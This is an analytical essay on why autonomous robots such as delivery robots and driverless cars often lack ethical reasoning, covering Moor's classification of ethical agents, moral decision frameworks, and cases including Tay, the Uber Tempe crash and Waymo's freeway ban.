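# The absence of ethical reasoning in autonomous robots' decisions

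## How robots decide, and where ethical reasoning would come in

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out without a person deciding at that moment. Examples include driverless cars and the small wheeled robots that deliver food along pavements. "Chooses" means only that software computes one action rather than another, and doesn't imply that the robot has a mind.

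For decades, few people worried much about the morals of industrial robots. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that these machines either worked away from people or could not damage their surroundings. Driverless cars travel among people and can cause damage. Delivery robots also share space with people, and they can wrong someone without touching them, for instance by parking across a ramp that a wheelchair user needs.

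Ethical reasoning is a step in a robot's decision process that compares possible actions by moral standards as well as by task success. Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines take moral considerations into account in their decisions.

### The decision cycle

Roboticists have long described a robot's work as a loop of sensing, planning and acting. Fahad Alaieri and André Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots* (2016), split the loop into five stages:

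1. Obtain information, from sensors or a data link.
2. Analyse it, by sorting and combining the data.
3. Generate alternative courses of action and compute their outcomes.
4. Select one of the alternatives.
5. Perform it, for example by switching on a motor.

Running this loop unaided is not enough for meaningful autonomy. Alaieri and Vellino point out that a machine lacks it if it can only ever make one decision, even if it needs no outside input. Their example of a robot with little autonomy is Baxter, a factory robot that repeats a few specific tasks and cannot handle surprises. If the software generates only one option, there is no choice for ethical reasoning to influence.

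In his doctoral thesis, *Ethics in Social Autonomous Robots*, Alaieri (2018) describes how a Starship Technologies robot delivers a pizza from the shop to a customer's door. He divides the process into ten stages, but five are enough to describe the trip. The robot receives the customer's address, fixes its position by GPS and scans the pavement with its sensors. It then analyses those readings to identify obstacles and possible paths, and changes its route when it finds a new obstacle. Next, its software generates alternatives for which roads to cross, where to park and when to notify the customer. The software selects among them, and the robot moves. The cycle repeats until the robot is back at the shop.

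A robot with no ethical reasoning can complete this trip. It picks the quickest route, or the one that uses the least battery, and its software does not evaluate any moral question.

Alaieri's example shows where ethical reasoning could enter a delivery robot's decisions. Once the robot has a list of alternatives, it could remove those that break a rule, such as a route where it could not keep to the speed limits or a parking spot reserved for pregnant women. It could then compare the remaining options by their likely consequences. The chance of hurting someone on each route depends on the traffic, schools along the way and perhaps past accidents, and a late delivery costs somebody money. A delay matters far more if the box holds medicine instead of pizza. Alaieri offers these checks as an illustration of what a delivery robot might do, not as a description of Starship's software, and he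 grants that some of his ethical stages may have no real-world example.

So ethical reasoning belongs at the third and fourth stages, generation and selection, but it depends heavily on the analysis before it. If the software has classed a crouching child as a bin, applying a moral standard afterwards will not protect the child. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, a module that vetoes attacks that would break the laws of war. Its designers had to assume that the weapon could already tell targets from non-targets accurately, and in their case studies they supplied the correct information in advance.

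How a robot generates its options matters ethically, but this is easy to overlook because choosing among them looks like the moral decision. Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Lab built robots that simulate the results of possible actions and score each one, partly by how close it leaves people to danger. The first version scored every possible action in its small arena. A later version, on a humanoid robot, scored only a limited set that the underlying controller proposed. Dennis and Fisher observe that the controller was therefore already using ethical considerations implicitly when it drew up the list. If the list leaves out an ethically acceptable action, a step that only ranks the listed options cannot choose it.

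The five stages suit software with separable parts. Many robots now use a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, to interpret scenes and plan actions. Such a model may combine analysis, generation and selection, which makes it harder to identify where an ethical step would go, but designers can still choose whether to include one.

### Four kinds of machine

The philosopher James Moor classified machines in 2006 by the role ethics plays in them. He restated the classification with examples in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007), and Czyszczoń (2025) reassessed its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

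An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. It doesn't matter how the machine decides, or whether it decides at all. Moor's examples include a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the need for slave boys to ride the camels. Alaieri's thesis wrongly describes the ethical-impact agent as one that decides whether to perform an act based on whether it leads to good consequences. That is close to the opposite of what Moor meant, and it would imply that the watch makes moral calculations.

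An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine, for example, checks that the account holds enough money, pays out the right sum and often caps daily withdrawals, but it has no concept of theft or fairness. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* classes an ordinary knife as an ethical-impact agent and the blunt plastic knife that comes with airline food as an implicit ethical agent, because someone designed the plastic knife to do less harm. The article classes most robots as ethical-impact agents. A delivery robot that halts for every obstacle is an implicit ethical agent.

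An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and uses them to choose an action. Moor expected such a machine to handle a variety of situations and resolve conflicts between principles. In his words, it acts "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". In 2007 he called explicit ethical robots futuristic. Eleven years later, Dennis and Fisher surveyed existing systems and found that researchers had built few explicit ethical agents.

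A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human. Moor held that machine ethics is possible even if no machine ever becomes a full ethical agent, though many people see a sharp divide between full agents and the other kinds. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a 2009 magazine version of the argument, Moor argued that explicit agents are the proper target because full agency is too ambitious for now and implicit agency is not enough.

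The line between implicit and explicit agents is the hardest to draw, and Moor allowed that it may sometimes be a matter of degree. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, object that Moor draws it by looking at a machine's internal reasoning, which outsiders often cannot inspect. They propose a test based on behaviour instead. It requires that some theory of which actions are ethical predicts what the machine does better than any rival theory, and that nobody can guarantee the machine will always comply with that theory.

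They illustrate this with a robotic floor cleaner in a house with a toddler and a staircase. If the manufacturer can prove that the cleaner will never push the toddler down the stairs, the cleaner is an implicit agent, even if its software is complex. If the manufacturer can show only that the cleaner weighs the consequences of its actions and generally avoids pushing the toddler down the stairs, it is an explicit agent.

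Their definition has the odd result that a perfectly predictable robot cannot be an explicit ethical agent, so anyone who wants robots that reason about ethics and are also fully predictable is asking for a contradiction. It also leads to disagreement about existing machines. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues cite a vehicle fitted with the ethical governor as an implicit agent, while Dennis and Fisher list the same governor among explicit systems. The broader usage, which counts the governor as explicit, seems better because the governor represents prohibitions and obligations and checks actions against them. Whether people can foresee the outcome is a separate matter and should have its own term.

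Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote *Moral Machines*, use a different scale, which rises with a machine's autonomy and its sensitivity to ethical considerations. A machine has operational morality as long as its designers can predict every situation it will meet. Once they cannot, it needs functional morality, because it must then process moral considerations itself when it selects an action, as Wallach explains in *The Conscience Of The Machine*. The highest level is full morality, that of a moral agent comparable to a human being.

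### Which standards, and who supplies them

Most of the literature on robots uses two sorts of moral standards for comparing actions. A utilitarian rule picks the action with the best overall consequences. A deontological rule requires or forbids a kind of action whatever its consequences.

Alaieri illustrates utilitarian and deontological rules with driverless cars. In one example, a car that cannot avoid a crash follows a utilitarian rule. It computes that going straight on will injure a child, while hitting a tree will probably leave its passengers unhurt because of the airbags, so it steers into the tree. Another car follows a deontological rule never to cross a red light, so it stays where it is even when an ambulance behind it needs to pass. Deontological rules can also conflict with each other. The philosopher Bernard Gert's list of ten includes "keep your promises" and "do not deceive",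 and a robot that has promised to keep a secret may be unable to obey both.

You can't always tell which sort of rule a robot follows by watching it. Alaieri and Vellino present a car that detects pedestrians and stops for them as ethical from a utilitarian point of view. Two years later, Alaieri's thesis used a car that brakes for objects as its example of rule-following with no calculation of consequences. The braking could come from calculating consequences, from following a rule without calculating them, or from a reflex with no moral content. Calculating benefits can also lack moral content, as when a delivery robot evaluates routes by the shop's profit, so Alaieri and Vellino go too far when they write that robots able to calculate and evaluate the benefits of their actions "must be considered ethical".

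Approaches also differ in how the standards get into the machine. In a top-down approach, programmers write in moral rules or a moral theory. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns acceptable behaviour from examples or experience. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach imagines a robot that tries out courses of action and receives rewards for the praiseworthy ones. A top-down approach need not be deontological, since a programmer who writes in a utilitarian formula is working top-down just as much as one who writes in the Ten Commandments.

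ETHAN, a research system that Dennis and Fisher describe, is top-down. It made decisions for simulated unmanned aircraft in emergencies. Its programmers ranked principles for it, including not colliding with people and not breaking the rules of the air, and when every available plan violated something, ETHAN chose the plan with the least serious violation. GenEth works bottom-up. Its developers collected ethicists' judgements on particular cases and used a learning program to extract a general principle for preferring one action to another. They later connected it to a simulated care robot, which had to choose among six actions, including recharging itself, reminding a patient to take medication and notifying an overseer. GenEth can show how two options compared on each ethical feature, so people can sometimes read a principle that a machine has learned. Alaieri and Vellino favour a hybrid,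 in which fixed rules block catastrophic failures and learning handles the rest.

### Trust, and the words around it

Much of the case for ethical robots rests on what people will make of them, and two groups of words get mixed up there.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a robot when something is at stake. A robot is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance, whether or not anyone trusts it. Acceptance is people's willingness to use a robot or live alongside it.

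Alaieri and Vellino describe how a robot could be trustworthy without being trusted. In their example, a robot faces a complicated version of the trolley problem, a dilemma in which saving several people means sacrificing one. The robot works through far more options than a person could and picks the morally correct one, but a human onlooker who can't follow the computation concludes that it acted wrongly. People can also trust a program that isn't trustworthy. Moor imagines a program with the millennium bug, meaning that it stored years as two digits and treated dates after 2000 as earlier than those in the 1990s. Anyone who relied on it in 1998 still got good results.

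People may reject a trustworthy robot for a role, or accept a robot they don't trust. Moor points out that a robot might be perfectly competent to decide what a woman should have for her next meal, but she might still have good reason to want to decide for herself. A pedestrian may not object to delivery robots on her street but still step well out of their way because she doesn't trust them to stop.

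The other group concerns what people can know about a robot's decisions. Transparency is the ability to find out how and why a robot made a particular decision. Predictability is how well people can tell in advance what it will do in a given situation. Explainability is the ability to give people understandable reasons for a decision after it is made.

Dennis and Fisher mention the "ethical black box", a recorder that investigators could use to reconstruct a robot's decision after something has gone wrong. Suppose a delivery robot carrying one swerves into a cyclist. An engineer might trace the swerve through thousands of recorded scores, which makes the decision transparent, but still be unable to explain it in terms the cyclist could understand. The recorder also would not have helped anyone foresee the swerve.

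A system's behaviour can also be predictable without being explainable, or explainable without being predictable. Dennis and Fisher note that drivers put up with satellite navigation that sometimes picks strange routes without explanation. A driver who has seen the same detour many times can predict it without knowing the reason for it. Microsoft's programmers did not foresee that Tay, a chatbot released on Twitter in 2016, would produce racist remarks, but the remarks were easy to explain afterwards. Tay learned from its followers' messages, and users had deliberately coaxed it into making them.

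Alaieri and Vellino use Tay as a warning about machines that learn, and they write that unpredictability "also means, symmetrically" that a robot's actions may be hard to explain. Tay is a poor example of this because its general behaviour is not hard to explain, although it is harder to say why it produced one particular sentence. Their other example, the Go program AlphaGo, fits better. When it played the champion Lee Se-dol in 2016, even its developers had difficulty explaining its mistakes and its brilliant moves.

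## The case that missing ethics is a problem in its own right

Engineers usually ask whether a robot does its job and whether it is safe. The idea that a robot could pass both tests and still be deficient because it lacks ethical reasoning is more recent. Rosalind Picard, a computer scientist at MIT, gave an early version of it in *Affective Computing*, her 1997 book on machines that recognise and respond to emotion: "The greater the freedom of a machine, the more it will need moral standards." Alaieri later quoted her when he argued for building ethical principles into robots. Picard's sentence is about the future, and it doesn't specify whether the machine must apply the standards itself or whether its designers could do so on its behalf.

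### From a forecast to a diagnosis

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, asked whether a machine can compute ethics, and wrote programs with colleagues to find out. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes several of them. JEREMY picked the action that would bring the most net pleasure to everyone affected. Critics objected that maximising pleasure sometimes gives answers that people find plainly wrong, so the team wrote W.D., which balanced several duties instead. MedEthEx gave advice on medical dilemmas, and EthEl reminded elderly patients to take their medication.

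Wallach and Allen had broader aims. In a 2006 article with Iva Smit, they wanted artificial moral agents to honour privacy, protect civil rights and further other people's welfare. Their 2009 book *Moral Machines* turned Picard's remark into a chart. All these writers saw a machine without ethics mainly as an unsolved research problem.

Alaieri and Vellino (2016) argued mostly about the future in their conference poster, *The Ethical Characteristics of Autonomous Robots*. They wrote that self-driving cars could already make decisions with ethical consequences and that people would increasingly have to trust such machines with their health and lives, so future robots would need to make ethical computations despite the added overhead. In his thesis two years later, Alaieri wrote that there had been "an absence of ethics in the design of robots" and that this absence had already caused failures.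 Because this later claim is about existing machines, it needs evidence that a prediction would not.

### The argument in four steps

Alaieri spreads his reasoning over a list of motivations and an account of gaps in the literature. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Robots already make choices that have ethical consequences.
2. They will make more such choices, with more at stake.
3. Nothing in their decision process weighs those consequences.
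4. So people come to harm that ethical reasoning would have prevented.

The argument is most persuasive when the robot is working as designed. Suppose a delivery robot can reach a house by two routes, and the quicker one passes a school gate as children are leaving. Its software scores routes only by time and battery charge, so it sends the robot past the school every afternoon to save forty seconds. An engineer would find no fault, because the software correctly picks the route with the best score, and the score doesn't account for the children. Safety tests may also miss the problem if the robot never hits a child but makes children step into the road to get round it.

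Alaieri gives a real example of this kind from software. When shoppers put one harmless substance in their basket, Amazon's recommender could suggest the remaining ingredients of a bomb. Other customers had bought those products together, so the program was working as intended. Alaieri proposes a rule against recommending products that are dangerous in combination, which would have changed the outcome even though there was no malfunction to repair.

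Alaieri and Vellino argue in *A Decision-Making Model for Ethical (Ro)bots* that when a machine causes harm and could have taken a less harmful course, the choice itself becomes ethically important. Working out who is responsible also becomes harder.

### Consequences, choices and vacuum cleaners

Step one is true but proves little on its own, because almost everything has ethical consequences. Alaieri and Vellino give the example of a spam filter that mislabels an important email. Alaieri even finds an ethical impact in a car's "Eco mode" button, which reduces pollution by saving fuel, though nobody thinks the button should reason about that impact.

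Step one therefore depends on the meaning of "choices", which the two authors define awkwardly. They write that deterministic systems, which always produce the same output from the same input, make no decisions or choices. Yet Alaieri writes in his thesis that ethical robots should apply their principles deterministically so that people can rely on them. Together, these statements imply that his ideal ethical robot never decides anything. It makes more sense to say that a robot chooses whenever its software compares available actions and selects one, however predictably it does so. By that definition, step one holds for driverless cars and delivery robots.

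Alaieri supports step two with sales figures from the International Federation of Robotics. In 2016 sales of personal and domestic robots rose by 24% to about 6.7 million, while sales of professional service robots came to only 59,706. There are more robots, then, but most of them are household machines that can do little damage. Alaieri had no figures for fully autonomous vehicles because companies had not yet deployed them commercially. Events since then support his forecast better than his own numbers did. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, was running driverless cars in 15 US metropolitan areas by November 2026.

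Even so, robots that make more choices with ethical consequences may not need more ethical reasoning. Alaieri himself concludes that some robots, such as vacuum robots, don't have to follow ethical rules. Although assembly-line robots can hurt people, he and Vellino had earlier exempted them because they repeat one routine in a controlled setting and have no alternatives to choose from. That reason doesn't apply to a vacuum robot, which finds its own way around a home where furniture, pets and children move. An imaginary example from Dyrkolbotn and colleagues, involving a floor cleaner, a toddler and a staircase, shows that the stakes can be high even in a home.

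A better reason to exempt the vacuum robot is that its manufacturer can deal with the dangers beforehand. A light machine with a soft bumper and a sensor that stops it at stairs has few ways to hurt anyone, so calculating the moral value of each path it could take would add nothing.

So a robot whose decisions have ethical consequences needs ethical reasoning only when its options differ morally in a way its software can detect and no fixed limit would handle the situation acceptably. Even the school route is a doubtful case by this test, because the delivery company could block that street between three and four o'clock. But the company would struggle to write such a limit for every street party, funeral and fire drill. Some critics deny that robots need ethics of their own even in such cases.

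### Three meanings of "absence"

Step three depends on what is absent. A robot may have no ethical module, the software that does ethical reasoning. Its makers may have given no ethical thought to its design. Or the robot may fail to behave acceptably. Alaieri distinguishes the absence of ethics in robots from its absence in their design, but treats both as causes of bad behaviour without showing how one leads to the other.

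He writes in his discussion of modules that nobody had yet designed an autonomous robot that could make ethical decisions. His thesis contains a counterexample, one of the Bristol robots that simulate the results of their possible actions. In a 2014 experiment by Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu, a stand-in for a human approached a hole, and the robot could keep both of them out of it only by moving right. The Andersons' programs also count against the claim, although most of them only gave advice.

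The narrower claim that robots on the market in 2018 had no ethical module is much more plausible. Still, Alaieri inferred the gap from a review of published work, which cannot establish what manufacturers put in their code. Having a module also guarantees little. Dyoub and colleagues judged in 2020 that no existing system was fully convincing as a source of trusted moral behaviour.

Critics who say a robot's design lacks ethical thought are criticising people, and the evidence for that criticism is mixed. Alaieri recounts that the US road safety regulator included ethical considerations in its 2016 guidance for makers of autonomous vehicles, then removed them a year later, saying that the area needed more research. Germany's transport ministry, by contrast, published twenty ethical rules in 2017. They put human life above animals and property, and they forbid cars to select victims by age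 or gender. A manufacturer can obey that prohibition without any ethical module by building a car that can't detect either.

Companies also make ethical decisions that do not appear to be ethical ones. Volvo sold pedestrian detection for its XC60 as an optional extra. During a demonstration in 2015, someone drove an XC60 at two people who trusted it to brake by itself, and the car hit them. Volvo's spokesman said the buyers had not paid for the feature. Whatever one thinks of the people involved, Volvo decided to make the protection of pedestrians depend on what the buyer was willing to spend.

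Acceptable behaviour matters most to anyone near a robot, and a robot may achieve it without an ethical module. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports an independent study of roughly 50 million driverless miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Driving that carefully requires good sensors and cautious limits, but it doesn't obviously require ethical reasoning.

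This is a problem for step four, because a missing module causes harm only if having it would have changed what the robot did, and that has to be checked case by case.

### Tay, Uber and Waymo

Alaieri distinguishes robot failures caused by an absence of ethics or a biased algorithm from those caused by system errors that have nothing to do with ethics.

A single failure can be both technical and ethical. Alaieri's examples of bias include Beauty.AI, an online beauty contest whose algorithm picked 44 winners from about six thousand selfies. Thirty-seven of the winners were white and one had dark skin. He attributes this partly to the mix of photographs in the training data. A statistician would call that sampling bias and treat it as a technical error, but the result was also unfair.

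Alaieri's main example of missing ethics is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was posting racist messages within a day of its release. Tay had no body, but Alaieri counts software bots as robots. An ethical module would have helped more here than in the other two cases, because Tay's software had the full text of each reply before posting it, didn't rely on sensors, and could always have changed the subject or stayed silent. A step that rejected racist replies would have stopped many of them, but it would have missed some that look harmless on their own, such as "I agree" in answer to a racist message.

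Alaieri overstates the case when he writes that Tay's design made no allowance for hostile users. In Microsoft's apology, Peter Lee, a vice president in its research division, wrote that the company had built in filters and prepared for many types of abuse but had overlooked this particular attack. So Microsoft had given the matter some ethical thought, but not enough. It had also chosen to let strangers influence what a public account would say. Without that choice, Tay would have avoided the scandal without any moral reasoning.

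The Uber case is harder to classify. On 18 March 2018, a test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Soon afterwards, Alaieri noted that *The New York Times* had explained how the crash happened but that nobody had yet explained why.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it discarded her previous movements whenever the label changed, so it could not predict her path properly. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but a feature meant to prevent needless emergency manoeuvres delayed its response by a second.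 The Board concluded that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of operators.

An ethical module that treated the software's predictions as certain would have changed very little. It would have compared the car's options using a forecast with no pedestrian in the way, which would have given it no reason to brake hard. A module that accounted for uncertainty might have done better, because an unidentified object moving towards the car's lane could be a person, and an unnecessary stop is far less serious than a death.

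But Uber's engineers had already made that trade-off when they decided how long the car should wait before reacting. They accepted a greater risk to people on the road in return for fewer false alarms. The crash therefore belongs in both of Alaieri's categories, because the software misread the scene and people had made a moral decision about how it should act under uncertainty.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and corrective steps by the company, but the problem came back. The department said the cars posed an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo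 autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

Whether an ethical module could have helped depends on how the software interpreted the closure. If it failed to recognise the closure, the case resembles Tempe, because a rule protecting road workers would not have been triggered. If it recognised the closure but still rated the lane as passable, moral weighing could have helped, because the safety of people on foot should count for more than a few minutes' delay. Even then, a flat ban on entering closed lanes would achieve the same result more simply.

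Another incident would be harder to prevent with a ban. Potter mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars deliberately hold back the vehicles behind them. Overtaking slow cars is normally acceptable. To reject the manoeuvre, the software needed to represent that these cars were slow on purpose and that the officers had the authority to hold everyone back. An ethical module that only estimated the chance of injury might have approved the overtaking because the road ahead was empty.

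The freeway ban is consistent with Waymo's low crash rate. An average over millions of miles is a poor measure of the danger to a road crew behind a line of cones, and the crew bears that danger without getting a ride in return. This was also the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in California over safety. After the first halt, people had to decide when the cars were fit to go back, and no module inside a car could have made that decision.

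## Why robots are built without ethical reasoning

Alaieri blames the lack of ethical reasoning in robots mostly on people. He complains that not all roboticists are experts in ethics, and that some companies give in to market forces and release robots without testing them ethically. He gives no data for either claim. Other researchers blame the limits of robot perception, moral disagreement, the law, or engineers' belief that ethics is their job and not the robot's. These explanations could all be true at once, but some rest on measurements and others on little more than assertion, and even a real factor may explain little of the problem.

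### Seeing and predicting

As the Tempe crash showed, a robot can't act on facts its software has missed. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi run by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian along the street after a collision. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that the car's perception software misclassified the situation, so its planner began to pull over when the car should have stayed put. Pulling over was disastrous because the software hadn't detected the woman under the car, though it is usually the responsible thing to do after a collision. They point out that an early error changes the information every later stage has to work with.

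To measure how well general AI models see, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* on 544 questions that most people find easy, more than half of which included a picture. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged about 86% when each had to get four closely related questions right on four tries each.

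Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects, though more than half of the miscounts were close to the correct number. A robot that follows a utilitarian rule needs these kinds of facts, such as which way a cyclist is heading and whether two or three people are standing at the kerb.

Extra reasoning didn't help much with vision. Cutting the reasoning effort of one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, from high to low reduced its consistency score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks. An ethical step is also extra reasoning, so there is little reason to expect it to correct a misread scene.

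These figures are not error rates for robots. The team kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, and 58% of the final set had pictures, so many visual errors were to be expected. Even allowing for that, the models' error rate on picture questions was roughly twice the rate on text questions, or more. A driverless car also has video, and often radar and laser sensors, and its sensors capture the same pedestrian many times a second. The order of difficulty probably does carry over to robots. The models did best on mathematical tasks and worst on vision, while the people who tried the questions did the reverse. An engineer who writes the rule "give way to children" will therefore naturally think that recognising a child is the easy part, when for a machine it is probably the harder one.

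It is harder to measure how well a robot can predict the ethical consequences of its actions. Dennis and Fisher note that a robot can simulate movements to estimate the risk of a collision, but that simulation doesn't work for risks to someone's free will, and probably not for risks to privacy within a family. They imagine a home-support robot whose owner smokes. People are entitled to smoke in their own homes, so the robot would have to find out whether the owner understands the dangers, which a physics simulation can't determine, and leave the matter alone if so. Alaieri doubts that a robot could even list all the consequences of an action, let alone weigh them. These arguments are good, but they are not experimental results.

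Better sensors, better models, and limiting a robot to a small, well-mapped area would all reduce the problem of poor perception. Poor perception does prevent any robot from handling every moral situation, but it doesn't explain why robots ignore the easy ones. Companies already sell robots with imperfect perception because they judge it good enough for the task, and some morally relevant facts require no perception at all. For example, a delivery robot needs only a map and a clock to avoid a school gate when pupils are going home.

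### Disagreement about what is right

Even a robot that saw everything would need a standard for ranking its options, and somebody would have to choose it. Dennis and Fisher observe that there is no consensus on the nature of morality, which values matter most, or how to decide between competing ethical rules. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) asks whether an automated system in emergency care should give priority to a wounded adult with a higher chance of recovery or attend to children first, whatever their condition.

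To build ethical reasoning into a robot, engineers need a specification and a test of whether they have met it. Nallur surveyed attempts to implement ethics in machines and found no agreement on which theory suits which domain, which technique suits which theory, or how to validate the result objectively. Many developers test the machine on dilemmas such as the trolley problem and declare success if it resolves them in a particular way, which shows only that it gives the answers they wanted.

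When David Bourget and David Chalmers polled professional philosophers in 2020, about 32% favoured deontology, 31% consequentialism (the family of theories that includes utilitarianism), and 37% virtue ethics, which starts from the character of a good person. But philosophers who disagree about theory can agree about what to do. In the standard trolley case, 63% would divert the trolley, killing one person to save five, and only 13% would not.

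Disagreement between moral theories is a poor reason to leave ethical reasoning out of robots in uncontroversial cases, since the theories would agree almost completely about most of what a delivery robot does. No serious moral theory approves of blocking a wheelchair ramp to save a few metres. In *Ethics of Social Robotics*, Torras concludes that no single theory can deal with every ethical issue in robotics, and she reports that roboticists mostly take a pragmatic approach that combines general principles with lessons from particular situations.

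Conflicts between rules are an obstacle to building ethical reasoning into robots. Alaieri asks how a programmer could let a robot break a rule in exceptional cases and still have it behave consistently, and he wrote in 2018 that there was no practical solution for robots yet. ETHAN, the research system for simulated aircraft, handled such conflicts by ranking its principles in advance, but that leaves open who should do the ranking. Designers might be well placed to decide that an aircraft should put avoiding people before obeying the rules of the air, but they have no special authority to decide how far a care robot should respect a patient's refusal of medicine.

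A body with recognised authority would remove this obstacle if it settled the answers for one kind of robot at a time, even if philosophers still disagreed. Nallur suggests something similar, a separate ethics for each domain, as a step towards machines that behave ethically.

### What roboticists learn

Critics often complain that roboticists lack ethical training. *Socially Cognizant Robotics for a Technology Enhanced Society* (2023) argues that roboticists' limited exposure to the social sciences leaves them less than fully prepared to predict how their technology will affect society, but it doesn't test this claim. The data that exist on roboticists' courses and papers give a less bleak picture.

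*Integrative Robo-Ethics* (Fleres, Veling and colleagues, 2023) describes how a philosopher spent months in robotics laboratories in Britain and France and made shorter visits to two in Italy. He gave a seminar on proposed European rules for robots, and 57 people filled in a questionnaire. Only 42% had heard of the proposals before the seminar. A third said they had met an ethical dilemma in their work, and 63% said they had not.

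The 63% figure is hard to interpret because the questionnaire didn't test anyone's ability to recognise an ethical problem. These researchers may have met dilemmas without recognising them, which would support the complaint about training. But someone who spends three years working on a robot's grip may not meet any. Fleres and colleagues consider one in three a high rate, since dilemmas ought to be exceptional.

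Psychologists call that ability ethical sensitivity. *Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics* (2024) describes a small attempt to examine it, using short stories about ethical tensions in disaster robotics. The paper notes that researchers have studied ethical sensitivity widely in healthcare and business, but that it has received "little to no attention" among roboticists. There is therefore too little evidence to say with confidence that roboticists lack it.

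The evidence on ethics courses is mostly about computer science. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of students' job searches in Canada and the United States, cites earlier work that found required ethics courses at only 33% of surveyed universities. But in the study's own check of degree requirements at universities that several of its respondents attended, 56% required a separate ethics course, and all but one of the others taught ethics in compulsory modules. Nearly all of these students therefore got some ethics teaching, though not necessarily on the right topics. In 2020, Casey Fiesler and colleagues found that none of the computing ethics syllabuses they examined covered military uses of technology, a surprising omission given that some students may go on to build drones.

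Robotics programmes differ a lot in how they teach ethics. *The Michigan Robotics Undergraduate Curriculum* (2023) includes a four-credit course on the ethics of AI and robotics that covers how to represent ethical knowledge in a computer. Zhu, Kerr and colleagues describe three teaching sites in *The State of Robotics Ethics Education*. The sites differ in location and in the students they serve, but all include questions of social justice. Even so, at one of them, an engineering university in the western United States, ethics courses often count as "less important", and technical instructors may have no training in ethics. A student who took the ethics module described in *Responsible Robotics* (2023) said it was "pretty much the first time" a computer science class had focused on the ethics of technology.

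*On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (Prates, Avelar and Lamb, 2018) searched paper titles for words such as "ethics", "privacy" and "responsibility". The collection included more than 34,000 papers from ICRA and IROS, the two big robotics conferences. The leading AI and robotics conferences had at most about 12 matches per thousand titles in any five-year period. Titles are a crude measure, since a paper can discuss ethics at length under a technical title.

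*The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* (2026) avoids that problem by covering full texts. It used a language model to read nearly 50,000 robotics papers from 2015 to early 2026, and about 6% mentioned any social impact. That share stayed flat while the number of papers per quarter grew from 80 to more than 3,100. Even a token sentence counted as a mention, so the share with a serious discussion must be smaller. However, the study covered social, ecological and sustainability impacts, and a paper could discuss ethical reasoning without mentioning any of them.

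The share is much higher where robots deal with vulnerable people. *Past, Present, and Future* (2024), a survey of robots for well-being, found that 41% of papers mentioned ethical implications. The two percentages measure different things, but the gap makes sense because a robot that comforts a lonely patient raises ethical questions immediately, while a better algorithm for controlling a robot's knee may raise none. A low average across the field therefore does not by itself prove neglect.

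More teaching would fix a lack of knowledge, and so would putting ethicists in laboratories, as Fleres and colleagues recommend. But none of these studies tests whether roboticists with more training build robots that reason about ethics, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. When the students in *Responsible Robotics* described a responsible roboticist, the representative answers were all about the person, such as someone who thinks about ethical implications before creating a technology, and none mentioned giving the robot its own ethical standards.

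### Cost and the rush to release

An ethical step takes money to write, computing time to run and a great deal of effort to test. Alaieri and Vellino concede the "greater cost and complexity of engineering" but don't put a figure on it. Nallur explains some of this cost with the example of a robot that scores the predicted results of its actions. A small error in the scoring code, even one that the computer accepts as valid, could completely reverse the robot's priorities. Only "expensive and careful experimentation" can provide reassurance.

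Alaieri also writes that companies have strong incentives to deploy products without including ethics in their design. This is plausible because buyers can compare the price and speed of two delivery robots, but can't easily compare how considerate the robots are to strangers on the pavement. A company that spends money on making its robots considerate therefore gets little credit for it. Alaieri supports his claim about incentives with reasoning and anecdotes, but doesn't measure what companies do.

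The accidents people usually cite on this subject are matters of ordinary safety. Yang and colleagues mention a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure AI, a maker of humanoid robots, alleges that its robots could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. If he is right, the remedy is to limit the force, and no moral calculation is needed to see that a household robot should have such a limit.

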